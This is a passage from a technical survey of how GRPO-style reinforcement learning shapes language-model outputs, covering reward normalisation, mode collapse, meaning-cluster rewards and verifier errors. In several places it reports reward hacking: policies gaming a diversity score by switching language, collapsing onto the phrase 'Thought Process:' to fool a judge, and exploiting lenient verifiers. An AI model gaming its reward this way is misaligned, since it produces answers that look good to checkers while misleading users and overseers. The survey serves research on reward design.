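GRPO can also magnify a gap before the penalty has any effect, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two responses get rewards of 0.80 and 0.81, the mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the same advantages. A gap of 0.01 that might reflect only a synonym therefore pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 1 between a safe dose and a dangerous one.

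Rewards of 0.80 and 0.80 would produce no push at all. Under this rule, nearly equal rewards aren't nearly as good as equal ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards is then roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise 0.05, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance. If all the responses are equally good, all of the variance is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that noise as large as real differences in quality would be. As a model improves on a prompt and its responses become more equal in quality, more of its training signal on that prompt may therefore be noise.

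The researchers tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without the division, using a reward model with continuous scores. They did the same for their own method, DARLING, which rewards variety as well as quality. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments. The last column shows the number of distinct responses out of ten, which averaged 5.28 before training.

| Method | Divides by standard deviation? | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Distinct responses |
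|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO | no | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | no | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every result except one, which fell by less than its margin of error. The division made little difference on maths problems, where a checker gives an exact 0 or 1. Both findings are consistent with the division doing harm by amplifying noise. But noise amplification explains little of the variety lost under GRPO. Training reduced the number of distinct responses out of ten by 3.2, and removing the division recovered only 0.2 of that.

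### Why training settles on one of several equal answers

Exactly equal rewards don't prevent collapse either. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to generate 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

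They blame the objective itself. Small reward differences become enormous differences in probability when $\beta$ is small, and equal rewards never help a rare answer to catch up with a common one. Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives. If $z$ is the good response with the highest reference probability, any other good response $y$ gets

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

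In the rainbow example with $\beta = 0.1$, this adds 0.04 to the reward for "green", and the ideal policy gives the two colours equally often. Many of the runs trained this way produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The method therefore deliberately rewards equally good answers unequally.

The objective explains why the model kept preferring 1, but not why 2 disappeared. If a run starts with reasonable numbers of both answers and ends with only one, something besides the objective must have removed the missing answer.

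Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute collapse to the optimisation. They built a small example with 100 possible actions, in which two separate regions earned the same reward. GRPO kept both regions whenever the KL penalty was above zero, which shows that collapse can be avoided when the policy is simple and the penalty is active.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could do it. They consider a policy with a separate adjustable score for each outcome, trained by small exact steps to maximise expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the average, then

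$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The probability multiplies the advantage, so the more common of two equally rewarded answers gets the larger update. Suppose a model starts with two equally rewarded answers, "red" at 30% and "green" at 20%, and a wrong answer at 50%. Both colours have an advantage of 0.5, so the right-hand side is $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$ and the lead of "red" over "green" grows. If we follow the equation until the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, "red" is at 82% and "green" at 17%. The odds of "red" over "green" have risen from 1.5 to 4.8.

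Sinha and colleagues go further, calling the collapse inevitable and saying the odds grow exponentially, but their equation doesn't support this for equal rewards. The advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear, and in this example the odds eventually grow only with the square root of training time. If every answer had earned the same reward from the beginning, the odds would not have changed. Their claim that the equation also holds under a KL penalty is harder to accept, because the penalty pulls the odds back towards the reference odds.

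One remedy divides an outcome's reward by how often that outcome occurs in the group. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good peaks, ordinary GRPO settled on one peak, while the modified version found all four. To use this with text, a developer needs a rule for deciding which responses count as the same outcome.

Dymetman offers a third explanation, based on what the policy can represent. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the ideal policy approaches a "filtered model" as $\beta$ shrinks. This is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the odds between right answers unchanged. It would preserve variety, but a real model may be unable to match it, because memorising one correct answer is much easier than spreading probability over all of them in the right proportions.

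He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as valid if the first and last symbols match. The policy has no access to the first symbol when it picks the last. At $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, although the filtered model would give about 49% to the other six valid sequences. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. A version with access to the first symbol also collapsed at small $\beta$, but much less when training started from the solution for a moderate $\beta$. So the policy's limits and the path of training can each cause collapse.

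Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study whole strategies, such as proving a result by induction or by averages. They treat responses as using the same strategy if training updates tend to raise or lower their probabilities together. In their experiments, accuracy dropped abruptly late in training under GRPO and four related methods, two of which included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They prove that, under certain conditions on learning rate and response length, such training concentrates on one strategy, while good accuracy requires several.

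They also prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent collapse if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough, relative to $\beta$. The proof doesn't cover exact ties, but strategies can have different success rates even when every correct response earns 1. Suppose two strategies are equally common and succeed 90% and 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.04$, the ideal policy over individual responses would use them in a ratio of about 9 to 8. If we treated the success rates as rewards for whole strategies, the ratio would be $e^{0.1/0.04}$, or about 12 to 1. The amount of collapse the theory predicts therefore depends heavily on whether rewards are assigned to responses or to strategies.

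Researchers disagree most directly about the KL penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard reverse form and recommend other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that forward and reverse penalties can both lead to collapse, and that the penalty's strength and the scale of the rewards matter more than the choice between them. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training sharpens the policy around some answers and suppresses valid alternatives. They think the penalty conflicts with the sharpening that correctness requires, because it makes the policy match the whole reference distribution. Dymetman also favours the forward divergence, but he would measure it from the filtered model, which is a different target.

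If one answer was already far more common in the reference model, the training objective alone can explain why it stays so. But if the odds between equally rewarded answers become more extreme during training, the cause must be the optimisation or what the model can represent. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by reporting the odds before and after training, as well as how varied the final answers are.

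### When unequal responses share a reward

False merges, which give unequal responses equal rewards, instead remove or weaken the training signal. A GRPO group with identical rewards gives no signal, and any signal that remains in other cases can still be too weak.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the rewards among the policy's own responses to a prompt. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten. The result holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

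They tested this on Pythia 2.8B, treating a strong reward model's scores as true quality. One training reward ranked every pair correctly but squeezed the scores together, giving a variance of 0.11. Five others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate reward improved true quality more slowly than less accurate ones. The gain in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to make the point. With longer training, an inaccurate reward can start to reduce true quality.

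Razin and colleagues used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would amplify both a weak signal and the noise, so a developer who wants to ignore tiny differences needs different settings from one who wants to learn from them.

Merging classes sometimes increases the variance of the rewards. Suppose the full, bare, rambling and wrong paracetamol answers are equally common and have true values of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which gives a variance of 0.14. A checker that scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0 raises the variance to 0.19, so the merged reward could teach the correct dose faster. But once the model stops giving wrong answers, the true values still have a variance of 0.04, while the checker's rewards have none.

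Even when the reward doesn't distinguish between correct answers, the model can drift towards the rambling one. Dymetman points out that, without a KL penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that uses all of them, so moving to the worst correct answer doesn't lower the policy's score. A KL penalty does lower it, but often only slightly. If the reference model's correct answers are 50% full, 30% bare and 20% rambling, the penalty for a policy that gives only rambling answers is $\beta \ln 5$ larger than for one that keeps those proportions. This is 0.064 with $\beta = 0.04$ and 0.0016 with $\beta = 0.001$, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1.

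Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, training with equal rewards favours whichever correct response is already more common, although the rewards themselves don't push the policy towards worse responses. Suppose a model gives the right paracetamol dose without a liver warning 30% of the time, the right dose with the warning 20% of the time, and a wrong dose 50% of the time, the same starting figures as for "red", "green" and the wrong answer. If the reward checks only the dose, training without a KL penalty would raise accuracy from 50% to 99%, but the share of all answers with the warning would fall from 20% to 17%. Among correct answers, that share would fall from 40% to 17%.

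## What happens when meaning clusters set or adjust the reward?

A reward that checks only the dose can let the liver warning gradually disappear from a model's answers, but it still depends on whether the dose is correct. Several training methods compute part or all of the reward from clusters of the model's own responses, so a response's reward depends on what else the model wrote for the same prompt.

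### Rewarding the most common meaning

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, introduced Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which trains a model without correct answers or a reward model. The policy generates a group of $G$ responses, a clustering method sorts them by meaning, and each response $y_i$ earns its cluster's share of the group:

$$r_i = \frac{|c(y_i)|}{G},$$

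where $|c(y_i)|$ is the number of responses in the cluster. GRPO's usual formula then turns these rewards into advantages. The average reward of a group is highest, at 1, when every response has the same meaning, which is also when semantic entropy is zero.

The table applies this to the ten paracetamol answers, of which six give 4,000 mg, three give 3,000 mg and one gives 8,000 mg. Each cell shows the reward, with the advantage in brackets.

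| How the method clusters the answers | 4,000 mg | 3,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.6 (+0.78) | 0.3 (−0.89) | 0.1 (−2.00) |
| Two answers with a liver warning split off | short: 0.4 (+1.00); with warning: 0.2 (−1.00) | 0.3 (0.00) | 0.1 (−2.00) |
| The six correct answers split into three pairs | 0.2 (−0.33) | 0.3 (+1.33) | 0.1 (−2.00) |
| 8,000 mg merged with 4,000 mg | 0.7 (+0.65) | 0.3 (−1.53) | 0.7 (+0.65) |

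With correct clusters, training makes the right dose more likely. If the clustering wrongly separates the two answers that include the warning, they receive less reward than the answers that give 3,000 mg, and training makes them less likely. If the clustering splits the six correct answers into pairs, training makes all six less likely and 3,000 mg more likely.

EMPO avoids some of these splits by clustering only the final answer, which the model is prompted to put in a box. For maths, a program compares the boxed answers by fixed rules. A warning outside the box affects neither the clusters nor the reward, so warnings can become less common during training, just as they do under a reward that checks only the dose.

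On free-form questions, Zhang and colleagues first tried DeBERTa, the kind of model that the original semantic entropy papers used for clustering. Training was hard to scale up and often led to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without giving better answers. Training worked after they switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check a student's answer against a reference answer. A clustering tool can therefore be good enough to measure uncertainty and still fail as a reward, because training makes any response that exploits its mistakes more common. For example, a lenient judge might match "3,000 to 4,000 mg" with either "3,000 mg" or "4,000 mg", so the vague answer would usually join a large cluster and receive a higher reward than it deserves.

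Zhang and colleagues removed free-form training questions that asked for a proof or had a reference answer longer than 128 characters, which also made clustering easier than it would be in ordinary use.

### How well EMPO works

The table compares EMPO with GRPO trained on correct answers. The maths scores are averages over five tests, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The third column shows the untrained model's scores with five worked examples in the prompt.

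| Model and test | Untrained | With five examples | EMPO | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 28.1% | – | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 30.7% | – | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

EMPO matched GRPO on maths without using any correct answers. Its lead with the 7B model comes from solving three more questions on one 40-question test, so the two methods are best treated as equal. On MMLU-Pro, EMPO did somewhat worse than GRPO at every model size.

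Most of EMPO's gain on MMLU-Pro may have little to do with better reasoning. Five worked examples raised the untrained 7B model's score by 14.7 points, compared with 18.0 for EMPO, and raised the 3B model's score by more than EMPO did. The untrained models could evidently work out many answers but failed to present them in the expected form. When Zhang and colleagues let each model try a maths problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the untrained model caught up with the trained ones. They similarly conclude that EMPO mainly makes a model select more consistently among abilities it already has.

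EMPO also requires a model whose answers are fairly consistent from the start. Llama 3 base models answered so inconsistently that training failed to converge, and EMPO worked in that family only on models already trained to follow instructions.

### When the majority is wrong

EMPO rewards the most common answer whether or not it is correct. If six of the ten answers had been 8,000 mg and only one had been 4,000 mg, the dangerous dose would get an advantage of +0.78 and the correct one −2.00.

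To limit this risk, EMPO skips any prompt whose semantic entropy is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. Very high entropy suggests none of the answers is reliable, and Zhang and colleagues argue that training on prompts with very low entropy is redundant and risks overconfidence. The thresholds can exclude a prompt that produces ten different doses, or one that produces the same dose ten times. They can't distinguish a correct majority of six from a wrong majority of six, because the entropy is 0.90 in both cases. EMPO also has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

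In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related reward, majority voting, which gives 1 to responses whose final answer matches the group's most common one and 0 to the rest. Accuracy improved early in training and then fell sharply. At the same time, the number of different final answers shrank until the model gave the same answer to whole batches of unrelated problems. A model that answers "5" to every problem earns the highest possible reward because all its responses match the majority.

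Their remedy still rewards agreement but limits which tokens the reward can affect. Each response's reward is the share of the group that gave the same final answer, as in EMPO, plus a bonus for putting the answer in a box. The update leaves out the answer's tokens, so training can make a line of reasoning more likely but can't directly make "5" more likely. The researchers also show the model pairs of its solutions and ask for a short final answer to each pair. Counting these extra answers makes the shares more reliable without generating more full solutions.

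On nine tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% with this method, 41.4% with majority voting and 43.9% with a reward based on correct answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the three figures were much closer, at 31.2%, 30.9% and 31.5%. The comparison makes majority voting look better than it would in practice, because Ye and colleagues used a validation set to pick the best version of each model from before it collapsed, and a developer with no correct answers would not know when to stop training.

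Leaving out the answer tokens removes the most direct shortcut, but a model could still learn to write "so the answer is 5" just before the box. Leaving them out also doesn't help when the majority is wrong. If the reasoning in most responses leads to 8,000 mg, training will reinforce it.

### Using disagreement to set the size of the update

Clusters do less damage when they don't decide which responses get the higher reward. In SEED-GRPO, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of that name, a checker gives each response 1 or 0 by comparing it with the known answer. Semantic entropy, $\mathrm{SE}(x)$, only scales the advantages:

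$$\hat A_i = A_i \cdot f\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}(x)}{\ln G}\right),$$

where $f$ gets smaller as entropy rises and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. The aim is to take smaller steps on questions that the model answers inconsistently, where the researchers think that large updates might make learning unstable.

SEED-GRPO scales the advantages of every response in the group by the same factor, so responses with equal rewards still get equal advantages. Wrongly splitting responses with the same meaning into separate clusters raises the entropy and shrinks the update, but it never gives a correct answer a lower advantage than a wrong one. The scaling is a problem for prompts with several good answers. If a prompt asked for a colour of the rainbow and the model's responses covered all seven, the entropy would be high, and SEED-GRPO would treat that variety as uncertainty.

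The trained model averaged about 58% on five maths tests, the highest of the methods compared. The entropy's contribution to this result is less clear. The default is a linear function with $\alpha = 0.02$. If that means multiplying each advantage by one minus the scaled entropy, advantages would shrink by at most 2%, and by only about 1% for the 6-3-1 group.

### Rewarding rare meanings

DARLING, the method that kept its responses varied in the comparison with GRPO, uses clusters in the opposite way to EMPO. Li and colleagues multiply a response's quality by the share of the other responses that differ from it:

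$$r_i = q(x,y_i) \times \frac{G - |c(y_i)|}{G-1},$$

where $q(x,y_i)$ is the score from a reward model or a checker. If a checker gives 1 to 4,000 mg and 0 to the other doses, each of the six correct answers earns $1 \times 4/9 \approx 0.44$ and the wrong ones still earn nothing. Multiplication therefore protects against rewarding an answer merely for being unusual, provided that wrong answers score zero.

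Reward models rarely score a wrong answer at exactly zero. Suppose one gives 0.9 to 4,000 mg, 0.6 to 3,000 mg and 0.5 to 8,000 mg. It ranks the doses correctly, but after DARLING's multiplication their rewards are 0.40, 0.47 and 0.50, so the most dangerous dose gets the highest reward. DARLING is better suited to prompts with many good answers than to prompts with one right answer and a reward model that gives wrong answers partial credit.

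A trained classifier decides which responses differ. For open-ended prompts, Li and colleagues trained it on NoveltyBench's human labels, which record whether a second response would add something for the reader. It agreed with people on 78% of 100 held-out pairs, about the same as NoveltyBench's own classifier, but handles much longer responses. GPT-4o and o1-mini agreed with people less often than either classifier. For maths, they trained another classifier to detect whether two solutions use the same strategy. It matched the labels on 89% of 200 held-out pairs, but those labels came from Llama 3.3 70B rather than people.

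On Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING had a length-controlled win rate of 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. It kept 5.49 distinct responses out of ten, about as many as before training, while GRPO kept 2.08. DARLING also did better on both measures with the 70B model. Distinct responses went from 2.95 before training to 4.26 with DARLING and 2.31 with GRPO, and win rates were 80.4% with DARLING and 73.3% with GRPO.

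The clusters account for only part of the better win rate. The standard GRPO run divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but DARLING doesn't. Without the division, GRPO's win rate with the 8B model was 52.6%, so the clusters added at most 2.6 of the 6.5 points. On creative writing they added less than a point, which is within the margin of error. Removing the division barely made GRPO's responses more varied, so it explains little of DARLING's gain in variety.

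DARLING also helped on competition maths, where a checker scored the answers. Compared with GRPO, it raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.5 points for a 4B model and 1.9 points for a 14B model. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

### How a policy can game the measure of difference

Li and colleagues also tried a measure of difference that takes much less compute: the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. On open-ended prompts, the model trained this way had about the same win rates as DARLING but produced only 3.59 distinct responses out of ten. Many of its responses evidently expressed the same idea in different words.

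On maths, the 4B model did slightly worse with the low-compute measure than with ordinary GRPO, getting 22.5% of single attempts correct compared with 23.4%. The policy often earned its bonus by switching to another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. Both produce word sequences that no other response contains, but don't help solve the problem.

A learned classifier is harder to game than a word count, but it can still let through differences that don't matter to the user, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The user asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and says they don't need to hear the whole thought process. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons that the user had asked it to leave out. Li and colleagues count the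 two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but someone who wanted only the name of a shop would consider them the same.

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found much less variety when they trained a model with DARLING. They trained Qwen3-8B with several methods and generated 64 responses to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. One alternative multiplies a response's quality by its average embedding distance from the rest of the group. Their own method, creative priming, leaves the responding model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for it.

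| Training | Quality, out of 100 | Distinct responses, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 18.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 |
| Quality times embedding distance | 87.5 | 37.1 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 39.5 |

DARLING had the best quality, but its slight increase in the number of distinct responses over the untrained model is within the margin of error. It also changed the model's style the most. Its responses became long and heavily formatted, and their use of common function words shifted three times as far from the original model's as it did with creative priming.

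The two papers' results may differ for several reasons. Albalak and colleagues give the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. In the original paper, that division cut DARLING's distinct responses from 5.49 to 3.35, so it could explain part of the gap if they used it here. They also counted distinct responses with NoveltyBench's original classifier, which processes at most 512 tokens and so may have missed differences late in DARLING's long answers. The classifier can't be the whole explanation, because the average embedding distance between responses didn't increase either. The result suggests that DARLING's effect on variety depends a good deal on the model and the training setup.

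### Why GRPO weakens a reward for variety

GRPO can work against any reward that depends on the rest of the group. Normally, subtracting the group's average reward reduces noise without changing the expected update, because one response has no effect on the rewards of the others. Under DARLING, however, a second "red" lowers the reward of the first.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequence exactly. Let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be the reward that a response $y$ can expect for itself, and $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other $G-1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in the group. The expected update follows

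$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(\mathrm{own}(y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y))\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Raising the group's average reward would require $\alpha$ to be +1, but subtracting that average makes $\alpha$ equal to $-1/(G-1)$. GRPO therefore favours responses that lower the rewards of the others, which is why the paper compares it to a tournament.

Suppose two responses each earn $q(1+2d)$, where $q$ is the response's quality and $d$ is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. If both have a quality of 0.8, "red" and "green" earn 2.4 each, while "red" and "red" earn 0.8 each. GRPO compares rewards only within the group, so every advantage is zero in both cases, and the model learns nothing from having given two different answers.

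Larger groups help, but only up to a point. If the bonus depends only on the differences between pairs of responses, GRPO gives it

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

of its proper weight relative to quality. That is a third for groups of four, three sevenths for groups of eight, and always less than half. A developer can compensate for this by increasing the bonus. DARLING multiplies the difference by the response's own quality, and Gao and colleagues prove that no increase fully corrects a reward of that kind when quality varies.

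How much this matters at DARLING's group size of eight depends on the reward's design. In exact calculations on small examples, GRPO reached 93% of the best achievable group reward when the reward used yes-or-no clusters, but only 70% when it used graded quality and embedding distances.

Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. Suppose a group contains "red", "red" and "green", all of quality 1, and each response earns $1 + 2D$, where $D$ is the share of the others that differ from it. The rewards are 2, 2 and 3. Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages are −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67, while Team-GRPO's are −2, −2 and +4. Both favour "green", but Team-GRPO does so six times as strongly, so variety counts for more when it conflicts with quality.

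In an experiment with Qwen3.5-9B on NoveltyBench prompts, the reward was quality multiplied by a bonus for embedding distance, which was meant to encourage variety. The untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers out of ten. With groups of two, GRPO reduced this to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. With groups of eight, GRPO gave 3.51 and Team-GRPO gave 4.55. GRPO produced better single responses at both group sizes, scoring 9.07 against 8.70 with groups of eight. A developer who wants one good answer per user may therefore prefer GRPO despite its bias.

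EMPO mostly avoids this problem because its reward is based only on agreement. There is no separate quality term that could outweigh agreement, and subtracting the average changes only the size of the step. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for majority-vote rewards. EMPO does need more than two responses, because two responses always get equal rewards, whether or not they agree.

### Rewarding agreement only among correct answers

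Combining a checker with a reward for agreement removes the danger of a wrong majority. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) first took, for each of 126 problems, the correct solutions most and least similar to the model's other correct solutions. Annotators judged the reasoning without knowing which was which. The reasoning contained an unresolved error or didn't support the answer in 35% of the least similar solutions and 22% of the most similar ones.

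This is a warning against treating every correct response as equally good and against rewarding difference for its own sake. But 31% of the least similar solutions were fully valid, so an unusual solution isn't necessarily bad.

RoAR adds a bonus to the usual reward for a correct answer. The bonus is the average similarity between a response's reasoning and that of every other response in the group, based half on embeddings and half on shared words. Incorrect responses get no bonus, however much they agree with one another.

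In the main experiment, a 1.5B model averaged 55.5% on five maths tests with RoAR and 49.5% with GRPO. When the researchers gave the bonus to every response, correct or not, the score was 51.9%. These figures come from single training runs and overstate RoAR's gain. Over three runs, its average gain over GRPO was only 1.7 points, and each method's results typically varied by about two points from run to run. The 3.6-point advantage of restricting the bonus to correct answers could therefore be partly luck.

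The evidence on reasoning is somewhat stronger. On 100 problems that all the compared models answered correctly, annotators found unsound reasoning in 18% of RoAR's solutions, 32% of GRPO's, and 37% of those from DRA-GRPO, a method that gives more weight to less redundant responses.

RoAR and DARLING treat a rare but valid solution in opposite ways. Suppose ten solutions to a problem are all correct and equally well argued, but seven use one strategy and three use another. For RoAR, suppose also that two solutions have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a strategy and 0.4 if they don't.

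| Reward | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 1 | 1 |
| EMPO, comparing final answers | 1 | 1 |
| DARLING with a checker | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Checker plus RoAR's bonus | 1.67 | 1.49 |

The checker and EMPO give all ten solutions equal rewards, which produce no training signal. DARLING and RoAR give them unequal rewards, with DARLING promoting the rare strategy and RoAR demoting it. Because all ten answers are correct, RoAR's bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the three rare solutions an advantage of −1.53, as if they were clearly worse. DARLING's choice is better if the aim is to keep several strategies available, and RoAR's is better if rare strategies more often contain hidden mistakes.

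### Equal quality scores within a cluster

EMPO gives every member of a cluster the same reward, but bases it on the cluster's size rather than the quality of its responses. DARLING does measure quality, but it scores each response separately. Members of a cluster share only the multiplier for differing from the rest of the group, so any mistaken gap between their quality scores remains. For example, the two colour-film answers mean the same thing but scored 7.469 and 7.719. In a group of eight where the other six responses differ from both, DARLING multiplies each score by 6/7, which gives 6.40 and 6.62. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.21, but training still favours the second wording for no good reason.

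Averaging the quality scores within the cluster would give both answers 7.594 and remove the gap. Gao and colleagues classify a dozen kinds of group-dependent reward from recent work, including bonuses for variety, penalties for repetition and majority voting, but they don't describe any of them as pooling quality scores within a cluster.

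## How could classes of equal reward be built and tested?

Classes of equal reward are easiest to build when the prompt has a known answer. A program extracts the final answer from each response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. For the paracetamol question, the program could convert "4,000 mg", "4 g" and "eight 500 mg tablets" to 4 grams. Having the same standard form is an equivalence relation, so the classes don't depend on the order of comparison.

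### Answers that a program can check

Someone still has to decide which forms of an answer count as the same. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the rule for one set of maths problems treats 64, 64.0 and 64.00 as one answer, while the rule for another set treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. A more flexible method subtracts one expression from the other and uses algebra software to check whether the difference simplifies to zero. The software can't always reduce the difference between equal expressions to zero, so *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) passes pairs that fail this check to three LLM judges and accepts the majority verdict.

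Many of these programs reject correct answers over trivial differences. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used checkers on correct answers rewritten in ways that kept them correct, such as adding a full stop. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Each checker was scored only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four tests differed slightly. With the default settings of one popular library, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

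One checker also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upwards but none below. Like a similarity threshold, this tolerance isn't transitive.

Rule-based checkers also reject many correct responses written by models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, re-examined 226,000 maths responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure leaves out the correct answers that the checker accepted, so it isn't the chance of rejecting a correct answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured that chance at about 14% on average. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, so these checkers make many false splits and very few false merges.

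LLM judges often make the opposite mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors, including these results:

| Checker and test | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, maths | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| LLM judge, maths | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, deliberately corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
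| Weak LLM judge, medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |

The last column, $J$, is one minus the sum of the two error rates. It equals the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, which would be 1 with a perfect checker. If the errors are random, a smaller $J$ mostly slows learning. Errors do more damage when the policy can learn to trigger them. For example, stock openings easily fooled one judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

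A more accurate verifier can produce a worse model. Huang and colleagues trained a small verifier to recognise more correct answers, and it did so on a fixed test. But when it was used to train a model, the model learned to exploit it and averaged 55.6% on maths tests, compared with 57.3% with the verifier as it was before the extra training.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect on problems whose answers are matrices, sets or equations. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across several tests. Training raised this to 16.3% with a rule-based checker and to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, but lowered it to 9.5% with a small trained verifier. On 168 disputed answers, the small verifier agreed with people 83% of the time, and its error rates there imply a $J$ of about 0.78. Random errors at those rates shouldn't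 push a model below its starting point, so the model probably found answers that the verifier wrongly accepted.

Even strong models make mistakes on hard cases. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of how well models judge scientific answers, favouring cases on which models disagreed. GPT-5 judged 84.9% of the cases correctly, and existing trained verifiers 75–78%. The paper's own verifier reached 86.3%, but its training data came from the same process as the test.

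Without a reference answer, a method has to compare responses with one another, so contradictory verdicts can arise again. Aggarwal and colleagues faced this when they generated eight answers to each new problem and needed the majority answer. They had a model compare every pair and kept a match between two answers only if it was sufficiently consistent with those answers' matches to the other six. They then joined matched answers into groups and required a group of at least five. The consistency check limits chaining, because a single mistaken match between two groups has little support from the other answers.

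Even with a reference answer, the standard for counting responses as equal can change which model looks better. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) scored models on 10,000 reading-comprehension questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 86.7 to 85.2 when answers had to match the reference almost word for word. Claude led 92.8 to 91.7 when an LLM judge gave credit for the same meaning, and both scored about 98 when the judge checked whether the passage supported the answer.

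### The same score from a judge

For open-ended prompts, two responses could be put in the same class if an LLM judge gives them the same score. Liu mentions this option but sets it aside because the judge would need a reference answer. The definition is circular if the same judge also supplies the reward. If that judge gives "4,000 mg" and "8,000 mg" the same score, the two share a class by definition, so the definition can't be used to detect the mistake.

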